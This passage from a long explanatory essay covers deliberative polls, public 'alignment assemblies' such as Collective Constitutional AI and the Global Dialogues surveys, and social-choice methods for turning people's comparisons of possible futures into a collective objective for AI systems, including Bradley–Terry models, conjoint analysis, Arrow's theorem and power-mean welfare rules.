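All five averages started on the liberal side of the midpoint, and all but the one for the economy then moved further from it. The scores are consistent with Sunstein's effect operating across the whole event, but also with participants finding the liberal arguments better on those four issues.

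More direct evidence comes from a 2022 article by Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn, who studied individual discussion groups in 21 deliberative polls. They found no general tendency for groups to become more extreme, and if anything groups moved slightly toward moderation. They also found no general tendency for groups to move toward the initial views of socially advantaged members, such as men and people with more education.

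This eases the concern that advantaged people dominate, but confident speakers from any background still could. If their opinions varied, they would pull different groups in different directions, and much of their influence would cancel out in a poll with 15 groups. It would not cancel out if confident people tended to share a view. In a discussion of Expansion, for example, people who love space travel might talk more than people who don't want to go.

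Fishkin or his close colleagues carried out much of this research, and he holds the trademark on "Deliberative Polling", which brings in money for his center. More tests by independent researchers would be useful, though these ties don't make the findings wrong.

### Whether the new opinions last

By July 2020, ten months after America in One Room, most of the changes in participants' policy views had faded. The average score on immigration had lost about 70% of its original change, and the score on the economy had lost even more, but almost all of the change on health care remained. Overall, Fishkin and colleagues found no lasting effect on policy views when they compared participants with the control group.

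The weekend may have had other lasting effects. Shortly before the 2020 election, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to a lasting increase in political engagement, since participants also followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. Participants had started out somewhat more educated and slightly more liberal than the control group. The researchers adjusted for such differences and still found an unexpected shift toward Biden, mainly among people with moderately liberal views.

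Central Power and Light, one of the Texas utilities, found more stable opinions. More than a year after its deliberative poll, it asked the participants about a plan to charge customers an extra 25 to 50 cents a month for a wind farm. They found the charge acceptable and said the company might consider doing even more. The company cited these answers when critics challenged the plan. However, the charge was small, and the company itself supplied the information about the project.

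Fishkin and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter much for public consultation if opinions drift back, because participants' judgments are most useful while the arguments are fresh. Later, participants forget details and return to their usual friends and news sources. This argument works well if a government wants advice on a decision it will make next month. The drift also doesn't necessarily mean that participants found a reason to return to their earlier opinions, since they may have forgotten why they changed their minds.

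The case for relying on a deliberative poll is weaker when a government will pursue the goal for decades. Some observers of the Texas polls thought participants' first answers were a better guide to how the public would react, because the public would never attend the discussions. If a random sample chose Leisure after a good weekend of discussion, the government would be shortening the working week for millions of people who had not heard the arguments, and for participants who might no longer find them persuasive. The government could explain its reasons more widely and repeat the poll with a new sample before each large step. If later samples kept reaching the same conclusion, it would matter less that individual participants' opinions fade.

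## Alignment assemblies and global dialogues on AI

A deliberative poll needs moderators, experts and a free weekend from every participant, which limits how many people and countries it can include. Alignment assemblies are usually held online and take much less of each person's time. The Collective Intelligence Project, led by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, began piloting them in 2023. "Alignment" means bringing technology into line with collective values, and "assemblies" means ordinary people coming together for a conversation they help guide. The organization wanted results within months and planned to pass them directly to AI companies and policymakers.

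Most assemblies have dealt with fairly narrow questions. Among the first partners that the Collective Intelligence Project lists, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked how government policy should respond to generative AI. Creative Commons, which publishes free licenses for creative work, asked what to do about companies training AI on that work. Anthropic's assembly was about how a chatbot should behave. It shows in detail how organizers can turn thousands of opinions into a goal for a machine, though none of the three asked people which future they want.

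### Rules for a chatbot

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. They used Polis, an online tool in which participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

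Polis sorts participants into groups that tend to vote alike. In this case there were two groups, A and B, and the team scored each statement by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Statements needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the final list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but multiplying the groups' agreement rates gives minorities some protection, because a statement can pass only if at least about 72% of each group agree. Suppose that group A has 90% of the participants and group B has 10%. If 95% of A and 50% of B agree with a statement, more than 90% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.48 and it fails.

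The protection depends on how the software divides people, though. A statement that 90% of every group supports scores 0.81 and passes if there are two groups, but scores 0.66 and fails if there are four. People whose views are too rare to form a group have no veto.

The team reworded the winning statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Together these formed a "constitution", which an AI system used to compare pairs of answers during the training of a new model. For comparison, the team trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas, but the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The public's model did about as well as the second model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on all nine social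 dimensions tested. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

Participants agreed a great deal. For the median statement, the gap between agreement and disagreement was 75 percentage points. But they voted on each statement separately, so nobody had to choose between, say, being helpful and avoiding offense. The team left such conflicts to the model. Separate voting is also why Karnofsky's respondents could nearly all support an end to hunger. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) points out that broad agreement also favors vague statements. One statement that did well was "The AI should always do the right thing". In a vote like this on futures, "nobody should die of cancer" would easily pass and "most adults should work two days a week" would probably fail. A planner would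 learn that people like Health, but not what they would give up for it.

AI companies have since consulted far more people without giving them much more influence. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI's 2023 program, reviews what became of the early experiments. The program paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public input, but Landemore says it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users how they use AI and what they hope to use it for. But a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026.

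### Guaranteed jobs or a guaranteed income

Some people who work on these methods want to use them to choose humanity's future. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines the "will of humanity" as every person's considered preferences across all possible futures, and proposes it as a goal for the most powerful institutions and AI systems. The paper leaves open how to combine billions of people's preferences into one decision.

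Assemblies rarely ask about whole futures. In the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys, people answer questions, give reasons and vote on each other's reasons. Round 8, conducted in 2026 with the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit concerned with sharing the economic gains from AI, compared only two futures. Of the 1,041 people surveyed in 64 countries, 52% preferred the "Guaranteed Jobs Society" and 39% the "Guaranteed Income Society".

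Jobs led clearly in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, but only by 47% to 41% in North America. People in financial difficulty also preferred jobs, except those who disliked their current job, who split about evenly.

The guaranteed jobs, with shorter hours and better conditions, were better than the jobs most respondents had. Only 27% said their current job met their own definition of a good job, although 67% said it made a meaningful contribution to the world. A government that protected existing jobs because of this result would therefore give many people something they hadn't voted for.

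Some of the reasons people gave were about values, such as "Because working is part of my purpose in life", which got 60% agreement. But many were predictions that people with a guaranteed income would become idle and drink, take drugs, get addicted to games or turn violent out of boredom. One respondent wrote that being paid to do nothing would "make us lazy and ruin our civilization".

People disagreed sharply about these predictions. Ten percent of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income can lead to dullness, violence and a loss of meaning, compared with 74% of participants in Western Asia. There were only about 16 respondents per country on average, so some of these groups must have been small and the exact percentages are unreliable. People disagreed less about the reasons for preferring a guaranteed income, such as being free to do meaningful things without having to work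 to survive.

So the 52% reflects both beliefs and values. Paul, who expects people with free time to become aimless, would probably vote for guaranteed jobs, but he might switch if trials of guaranteed incomes found that most people stayed active. Someone who sees work as part of their purpose in life would have no reason to switch. A follow-up survey could separate the two by asking which society respondents would choose if most people stayed active in both.

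The Collective Intelligence Project recruited respondents through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. Of these respondents, 67% were under 35 and 98% encountered AI at least once a week, and they tended to live in cities. Their age alone probably didn't decide whether jobs or income won. Jobs led by 13 points in this sample, so income would win in a population that is half under 35 only if younger people preferred jobs by more than 38 points and older people preferred income by an even wider margin. Older people may have leaned toward jobs instead, since 79% of respondents aged 56 to 65 agreed with some of the predictions about idleness.

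Adjusting for age wouldn't correct for all the other ways people on Prolific are unusual. They earn money from small online tasks, which might affect their views on jobs. People without reliable internet access couldn't take part, and they may want different things from a future run largely by machines.

### Free services or cash

Round 8 also produced the two results that seem to conflict. For their community, 57% of respondents chose free public services and 10% chose cash, but 67% wanted a global AI fund to send people cash. Only 9% chose the fund's other main option, government grants or better public services. If everyone answered both questions, at least 57% wanted cash from the fund but chose something else for their community.

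Some of this could be plain inconsistency. If people construct their preferences while answering, they may think of hospitals when asked about a community and of payments when asked about a fund. But a reversal this large probably has other causes too.

The Collective Intelligence Project attributed this to distrust of governments. 56% of respondents distrusted their government to do what is right, while 27% trusted it to some degree. Corruption was also the most common worry about an AI wealth fund, at 49%. The share who distrusted their government is close to the share who must have changed their answer, but they may not have been the same people. The organization publishes its data, so other researchers could test the explanation better by checking whether people who trust their government changed their answers less often.

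The questions also differ in that the first is about what a community should have and the second is about how a distant organization should deliver help. A global fund can send money to a phone in Kampala, but it would struggle to run a hospital there without the government's cooperation. Someone could consistently want a free hospital most and still prefer cash to a government grant they expect officials to steal. In the second question, the answer that mentioned public services also mentioned government grants, which may have put off people who wanted only the services.

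The most likely explanation seems to be that people were answering two different questions, and that distrust affected their answers to one of them. A value function fitted to both sets of answers that ignored this difference would give cash a high value in one place and a low value in the other. A planner would do better to treat the services as the goal and the cash as a way around governments that people don't trust. If a government became more trustworthy, its citizens might want the fund to pay for services instead.

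### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues try to avoid such confusion by asking people about their values rather than their preferences. Preferences, they argue, depend on what people currently understand about their options, whereas values are what people really care about. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, and sees paying attention to as part of living well. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the concern for quiet reflects a value.

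With support from OpenAI's grant program, the team tested the method on 500 Americans chosen to match the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants considered a difficult question someone might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would focus on when answering. If they offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices in their own lives and looked for the value behind the slogan. It summarized the result on a "values card", which they could edit.

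Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person moved from one value to another. They said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the team drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Each arrow applies only to a certain context, such as advising someone in distress.

To find the best values for a context, the team used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if many arrows point to the value it comes from. Suppose participants judge honesty wiser than politeness, and honesty with tact wiser than honesty. Honesty with tact then also benefits from the votes for honesty over politeness, although nobody compared it with politeness directly.

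This could help the graph reflect relevant experience. "Informed Autonomy" was the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

When the team showed participants where their value had ended up in the graph, 89% thought its position was fair. It is unclear how much of this agreement came from the stories. The team instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been judging how well it wrote. The team acknowledges that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by telling half the participants the story in reverse and seeing whether they still preferred the same value.

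If the cards were used to compare futures, they would probably show that Ines and Paul share a value, but not whether people in Leisure would spend much of their free time together. So a planner would still need a forecast to choose between Leisure and Health. Klingefjord and colleagues also warn that the graph may work poorly in situations very different from any people have faced, and Expansion would put people in many such situations.

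### Proposals for 2026 and beyond

In 2026, several groups proposed assemblies that would influence decisions about AI as a whole. Landemore would ideally like people in as many countries as possible to deliberate in person, followed by a global citizens' assembly. She made that case in 2023 with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, but now worries there may not be enough time. In August 2026 she proposed starting with a faster version. AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it should never do. Within months, this would produce a draft global constitution for AI, which people would then discuss with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could approve, change or replace the text.

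In September, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed a different role for a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They compare the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down alone is worth 0. The company should slow down if it estimates the chance that the others will too at above 40%. Landemore and Tang argue that an assembly independent of companies and governments could help raise that estimate by serving as a witness that all sides believe.

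Landemore and Tang's argument fails if one side would rather win the race than share a slowdown, because reassurance wouldn't change that preference. They think a temporary lead isn't worth the risk of ruining everyone, including the country in the lead. They may be right, but the US and Chinese governments would have to believe it too.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to connect many small assemblies to the United Nations. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (Davies, Field Reid and colleagues, 2026) calls for "docking points" where international bodies would consider local assemblies' conclusions. It was published on 6 July, as the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened. Connected by Data (2026), a British organization that helps run the campaign, wants hundreds of community assemblies to contribute to the next Global Dialogue. The organization had no dedicated budget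 for this at the end of July, and the campaign was still holding workshops in September to design a toolkit for the assemblies.

### Who takes part and who sets the questions

Landemore concedes that a consultation through chatbots would reach a huge but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity, and so have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of throwing the constitutions away. This is a fair point about documents that people can amend, but it is much weaker for a decision to build a superintelligence, which the people left out might not get a chance to correct.

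Adding participants doesn't by itself make a sample representative. In its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, the Collective Intelligence Project described more than 6,000 people across seven rounds as coming from "a representative sample of the globe". In its posts on the later rounds, it is more careful and says that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. Random selection would help, but a representative global assembly might be ignored where it matters most. About four of every 100 members would be American, so the US government could easily dismiss the assembly's advice as foreign.

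Whoever sets the questions also has a lot of influence. Round 8 asked people to choose between two societies in which AI does most tasks, so nobody could vote for a future with less AI. In the Anthropic experiment, the team started the discussion with 21 statements, seven of them taken directly from ideas in the company's own constitution. Huang and colleagues think this made little difference, because participants added so many statements and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the original ones.

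The team's decisions about what to remove may have mattered more. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. An AI agent with access to email could, so whether it should is now a real question, and the participants never got to vote on it. The team also kept 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's constitution, which made the models easier to compare but had nothing to do with what the public wanted. Two independent teams could measure the effect of such decisions by each turning the same raw statements into a constitution and comparing the results.

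Under Landemore's plan, AI systems would help people shape the outcome. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading models often have more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. If these models summarized what hundreds of millions of people said, they could leave out the disagreements a global constitution needs to address. Landemore would use several models and report regional differences separately. Human assemblies would then check the text, but they would start from the models' draft.

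### Whether anyone has to follow the results

None of these assemblies can force a government or company to act. Landemore's proposed global constitution would bind countries only through reputation and pressure built up over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Davies and colleagues ask leaders to hear, consider and engage with assemblies' conclusions, but leaders can do that without changing their decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research should focus less on temporary assemblies and more on the lasting publics that shape collective behavior. Unlike an electorate, an assembly that disbands after a few weekends can't vote out a government that ignores it.

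In Round 9 of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, 49% of respondents said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view wouldn't change anything. Another consultation that changes nothing could easily confirm this belief.

But making the results binding would be risky while they are as vague as "always do the right thing", because whoever interpreted the words would have the real power. The public also seems wary of binding results. Only 13.5% of Round 9 respondents would base new policies or rules on common ground identified by AI, and 66% said that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Round 8 respondents were similarly cautious about giving power to ordinary people. Most wanted a large representative council to run a global AI wealth fund once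 the fund reached full size, but 48% wanted council members chosen mainly for their expertise, and 34% preferred elections.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests a narrower role. An assembly would say in advance what society values and how much risk it accepts, and would set limits on what officials may do in an emergency. Experts would diagnose technical failures, and officials would respond within those limits. Afterwards, an assembly would judge whether the officials had acted legitimately. This division of roles would also suit the witness that Landemore and Tang have in mind. Ordinary people can't inspect an AI system themselves, but they can judge whether a company kept a promise once independent experts have reported what it did.

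The same arrangement could work for a choice like Leisure. An assembly could say that a shorter working week is worth having only if people don't end up lonelier. The government could then try it in a few regions, and a later assembly could review the results and judge whether to continue. The government could still ignore that verdict, but only in public and against a standard that citizens had set before anyone knew the result.

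## From individual comparisons to a collective objective

An assembly can say that a shorter working week is worth having only if people don't end up lonelier, and officials can work out what that means in practice. But an optimizer needs a number for every future it considers. To get those numbers from people's comparisons, someone has to estimate what each person values and then combine the estimates.

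### What a 73% majority means

The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often people will choose one future over another from the gap between the two futures' values. Researchers run it backwards, from choices to the gap:

v(A) − v(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the share of choices that favor A, and ln is the natural logarithm. If 73% of people choose Leisure over Health, the gap is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.

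The model gets this number by assuming that everyone has the same values and answers a little randomly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that standard ways of training chatbots on people's comparisons treat those people as interchangeable, so that disagreement looks like noise around a shared truth. But 73% could also come from a population that firmly disagrees, or from one in which many people don't care. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers to a forced choice can't tell such populations apart, however many answers there are. Their formulas give these figures for three populations that all produce 73%:

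| Population | Share who contradict themselves when asked twice | Share who pick "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans mildly toward Leisure | 39% | 0% |
| 73% firmly prefer Leisure and 27% firmly prefer Health | 0% | 0% |
| 46% firmly prefer Leisure and 54% don't mind | 27% | 54% |

People who don't mind pick at random, so half of the 54% end up choosing Leisure and bring its total to 73%.

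The model's estimated gap is 1 whether everyone leans mildly toward Leisure or 27% of people firmly prefer Health, but a government would want to know which is true. Choosing Leisure would upset hardly anyone in the first case. In the second, more than a quarter of the country would live in a society they would consistently vote against.

As the table suggests, a researcher can find out by asking some people the same question twice and letting others answer "no preference". Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and their proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Real respondents may remember what they said and repeat it, which would make a wavering population look firmly divided. Waiting a few weeks before asking again would probably help. The researcher also has to record who gave which answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*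 (2025) proves that, without this information, a broad class of statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much people's preferences vary.

Both mild and deep disagreement occur in practice. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares four datasets of people's choices. In the kidney allocation and food donation datasets, people mostly agreed on which considerations should count in favor of an option but differed on how much weight to give them. In Moral Machine, which is about whom a self-driving car should spare, and Community Alignment, which is about chatbot answers, many people wanted opposite things. Choices between whole futures seem likely to involve both kinds of disagreement. Nearly everyone wants less disease, but some people would love to see settlements on Mars and others would hate the expense.

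Researchers can also record how long people take to answer, since people tend to decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices and response times together can reveal a population's average preference when choices alone cannot. The proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious before committing to an answer. That may be roughly true when people compare two short texts, but it seems less likely when they compare two pages about the year 2050, because some may take longer simply because they read slowly or are trying to picture the future described.

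### Estimating a weight for each feature

A planner also needs values for futures that nobody compared. In a conjoint experiment, researchers set each feature of every option at random, much as Benjamin and colleagues did with aspects of well-being. A future might have a two-day or a five-day working week, major diseases or none, and settlements on other planets or none. Because the features vary independently, futures with a two-day week are as healthy on average as those with a five-day week. If people choose futures with a two-day week more often, the working week must be the reason.

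*Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) set out the method in the form political scientists now use. The usual result is an average effect for each feature, which is how much the chance of choosing an option changes when that feature changes, averaged over the combinations of other features in the experiment. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) lists the standard assumptions, which include that earlier questions don't affect later answers and that the order of the options doesn't matter.

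Researchers estimate average effects of features because they can't test every combination. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) describes a well-known survey in which 1,407 American adults chose between imaginary immigrants. The features allowed more than 1.4 million profiles, so the vast majority were never shown to anyone. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) gives this as the reason such studies mainly report average effects.

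The averages are valid as averages, but it is risky for a planner to add them up to score a combination that nobody saw, because features can affect each other's value, as they did in Walden Two. Suppose that a two-day week makes people 20 percentage points more likely to choose a future with busy local clubs, and 10 points less likely to choose one without them. If half the descriptions mention clubs, the average effect is +5 points. If 80% do, it is +14, and if 20% do, it is −4. The researcher's choice of mix therefore determines whether the two-day week looks like a benefit or a drawback. None of these averages is right for an actual town, where the effect is +20 if it has busy clubs and −10 if it doesn't.

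*Governing Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of a weight that depends on context. Its 14,239 respondents in seven countries chose between proposals for regulating AI that differed in three features. They chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and this preference was similar for AI in workplaces, policing and war. They preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies for policing and war, but had no clear preference for workplaces. Three features with two levels each give only eight possible proposals, so researchers can check directly whether the weights are additive. A description of a whole society has far too many features for this check.

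An average effect can also point the opposite way from what most people want. Suppose 30 of 100 people always choose the future with settlements on other planets. The other 70 would rather not have settlements, but they care more about free time and health, and consider settlements only when the two futures are equal in both, which happens in a quarter of pairs. In the remaining pairs, they choose based on free time and health, and pick the future with settlements half the time. Futures with settlements will then win about 56% of the time, although 70% of people would rather not have them. This may be the right result if the 30 care a great deal, but a planner would be wrong to read 56% as the share of people in favor.

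Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a value function built by adding up features can score future B above future A even when everyone prefers A. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, so the fitting procedure may get a pair wrong if that pair has little effect on the overall fit. The proof shows only that such a case is possible, and it would take an unusual population to produce one. A researcher can easily check for the problem by comparing the fitted scores with any unanimous or nearly unanimous answers.

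### Three futures without a majority winner

Even perfect knowledge of what each person prefers leaves the problem of combining people. Take another 100 invented voters:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Leisure | Health | Expansion |
| 35 | Health | Expansion | Leisure |
| 25 | Expansion | Leisure | Health |

Voters prefer Leisure to Health by 65 to 35, Health to Expansion by 75 to 25, and Expansion to Leisure by 60 to 40. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

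Whatever the government chooses, a majority would prefer some other option. An official who sets the order of votes can also make any of the three options win. If people vote first on Leisure against Health and then on the winner against Expansion, Expansion wins. Leisure or Health would win if it entered last instead.

Leisure wins with 40 votes if only first choices count. The Borda count can be computed by giving a future one point each time a voter ranks it above another. (Giving three, two and one points instead would add 100 to every total and change nothing else.) Leisure gets 105 points, Health 110 and Expansion 85, so Health wins, although 65 of the 100 voters prefer Leisure to Health.

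The Bradley–Terry model agrees with the Borda count here too, and Halpern and colleagues explain why. The best-fitting values make each future's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, which is its Borda score. So if every pair comes up equally often and each future can take any value, the model always ranks futures as Borda does. For these voters, it gives about 0.34 for Health, 0.27 for Leisure and 0 for Expansion. These values predict that 48% of people prefer Leisure to Health and 57% prefer Leisure to Expansion. The real figures are 65% and 40%, so the model gets two of the three majorities backwards. No other set of values would get all three right, because the majorities form a cycle and numerical values can't.

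Some developers replace each split answer with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to ranking options by how many majority contests they win. Here each future wins one, so all three tie.

Borda tends to pick options that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. That may suit a country choosing one future for everyone. Critics object that it favors bland options over distinctive ones, and Health is the blandest of the three.

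### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule avoids every problem of this kind dates from around 1950. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a single collective ranking, and asked for five things:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
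- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where they rank anything else.
- No one is a dictator, whose preference for one option over another always prevails.

No rule for a finite group of two or more people meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails the second, as the cycle shows. It would avoid cycles if everyone's preferences were single-peaked, but restricting preferences in this way gives up the first condition. The Borda count fails the fourth, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose six of the 40 people who like Leisure best come to prefer Expansion to Health. Health drops to 104 points and Leisure wins with 105, although nobody has changed how they rank Leisure against Health.

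This failure matters a lot when a researcher decides which futures to include. If the survey has two versions of Health that differ only in the diseases they mention, and people choose between them at random, each version gets 160 points, Expansion 110 and Leisure 170. Leisure now wins because the researcher described Health twice. Halpern and colleagues discuss the same problem in chatbot training, where a model may produce many paraphrases of one answer. One remedy is to give less weight to options that closely resemble others. This works if the researcher can measure how similar two options are. That is already hard for paragraphs of text, and it is harder for societies because people may disagree about whether a future with a two-day work week and one with a three-day work week are nearly the same.

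The list of options can also affect what each individual prefers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, describe the compromise effect. Offered a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 and an excellent one for $20, people tend to pick the good one. If an outstanding product for $25 replaces the mediocre one, more of them pick the excellent one. Similarly, a two-day work week might look moderate beside a future with no paid work, and extreme beside one with a four-day week. Arrow's theorem takes each person's ranking as given, so this problem is in addition to the ones he found.

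Arrow's options were social states, his term for complete descriptions of a society, down to how much of each good every person has and how much work they do. Leisure, Health and Expansion are much less detailed, so some of the disagreement among the 100 voters may be about facts. The 35 who put Leisure last may expect, as Paul does, that most people would drift. If good evidence persuaded 11 of them to move Leisure above Expansion, Leisure would beat Expansion by 51 to 49. It would then beat both of its rivals, ending the cycle. Better information can remove a particular cycle in this way, but the next set of voters could still produce another.

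Another response is to choose by lottery instead of looking for a single winner. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which set each option's chance of winning so that no other option or lottery beats them on average in majority votes. For the 100 voters, the chances are 50% for Leisure, 30% for Expansion and 20% for Health. Health is the Borda winner but gets the smallest chance, which shows how much the rules can differ.

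In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that when there are two options and one is barely ahead, both the Borda count and maximal lotteries give it all the probability. They want each option's probability to reflect how many people rank it first, but pairwise percentages don't contain that information. For example, half of one population might rank Leisure first, Health second and Expansion third, while the other half rank them in reverse. In another population, half might rank Health first, Leisure second and Expansion third, while the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison is a 50–50 tie in both populations, but Health is the first choice of nobody in the first population and of half the people in the second. Their method therefore starts by working out which distributions of first choices could have produced the observed percentages.

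Giving each option a chance or a share works better for a chatbot, which answers millions of questions and can answer them in different ways, than for a country. Hardly anyone would accept a lottery to decide how their grandchildren will live, but a government could apply proportionality by dividing a research budget or trying different policies in different regions.

### How strongly people care

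Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only people's rankings. If researchers also know how strongly people feel, they can use rules that the theorem doesn't cover. They can then give weight to how badly a minority would suffer, which is ignored when they only count the people on each side.

When preferences are averaged, a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a large majority with weaker ones. Suppose that for 80 people out of 100, Leisure is better than Health by 2.35 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and that for the other 20, Health is better by 10. The model predicts that about 73% of choices will favor Leisure, but the average gap slightly favors Health. A population in which everyone prefers Leisure by 1 would also give about 73%. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that the percentages for a pair of options can't reliably show which one is better for people on average.

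The averages are meaningful only if one person's 10 is comparable with another's. Economists call this interpersonal comparison, and many have been wary of it because nobody can directly observe how strongly two people feel. People do make rough comparisons all the time. A family can usually tell that one child's dread of moving house outweighs another's mild wish for a bigger bedroom. Researchers surveying strangers know much less about them, and someone who scores everything 1 or 10 may feel no more strongly than someone who keeps to the middle.

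If we accept the numbers, we still need a rule. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study a family of rules called power means, which cover the best-known options:

M = (w₁u₁ᵖ + w₂u₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

Each u is a person's or group's value for an outcome, and the weights w add up to 1. The number p sets how much the rule favors the worse off. At p = 1, M is the ordinary average, which utilitarians favor. As p approaches 0, M becomes the Nash product, ∏ uᵢ^wᵢ. In the limit as p falls toward minus infinity, M depends only on the worst-off person or group.

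Here are some invented values that fit the rankings of the 100 voters:

| | 40 people | 35 people | 25 people | Average | Nash product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure | 10 | 1 | 7 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Health | 5 | 9 | 3 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Expansion | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4 |

Leisure has the highest average, Health has the highest Nash product, and Expansion is best for whoever is worst off. The extra information lets us avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but the planner still has to decide how much inequality to accept before choosing a future.

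With the Nash product, nobody gains by doubling all their scores, because the product rises by the same proportion for every future and the order stays the same. But the product depends heavily on where the scale starts. In a survey of thousands, somebody will surely give Leisure a 0, which makes its product zero however much everyone else would enjoy it.

### What one or two questions per person can reveal

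The number of comparisons each person must make depends on which rule the planner wants to use. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the best average, but not to find out how unequally people would benefit. Two per person are enough for both, and even to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

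To see why the second question helps, imagine two countries, one where people care only about free time and one where they care only about space exploration. In each country, half the people want more of it and half want less. If each person answers only one question, every comparison splits 50–50 in both countries, so a planner who wants to avoid a bitter conflict can't tell whether to leave the working week or the space program alone.

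Suppose we ask everyone whether they would prefer today's society or one with a lot more free time and slightly more exploration. We then ask the same question with slightly less exploration instead of slightly more. In the first country, everyone who chooses change in one question also chooses it in the other, while in the second country, everyone who chooses change in one question rejects it in the other. Each question alone still splits 50–50 in both countries, so we can tell them apart only by looking at each person's two answers together.

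These results depend on demanding conditions. Each person's value for a future must be a sum of weighted features, a condition that the local clubs in the earlier example would violate. Researchers must also be able to write a pair of options that differ in any mixture of features they choose. AI developers may come close to this with chatbot answers, but it is much harder with futures, because people who read about more free time will also imagine changes in income, companionship and status.

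Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, so someone can care intensely about the working week only if they care less about everything else. This resembles giving each person one vote, and it may be the fairest assumption available. But it assumes an answer to the problem of comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and a person whose life depends on a cure for heart disease might reasonably object.

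The researchers found that a single question can replace two if it asks whether a person strongly prefers one option. This would make surveys shorter, but "strongly" would have to mean the same to everyone. Asking two ordinary questions seems safer. It takes little extra effort, and large surveys usually ask more than one question anyway. It is important to keep each person's answers together in the analysis instead of pooling all the answers into one set of percentages.

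### Which compromises people prefer

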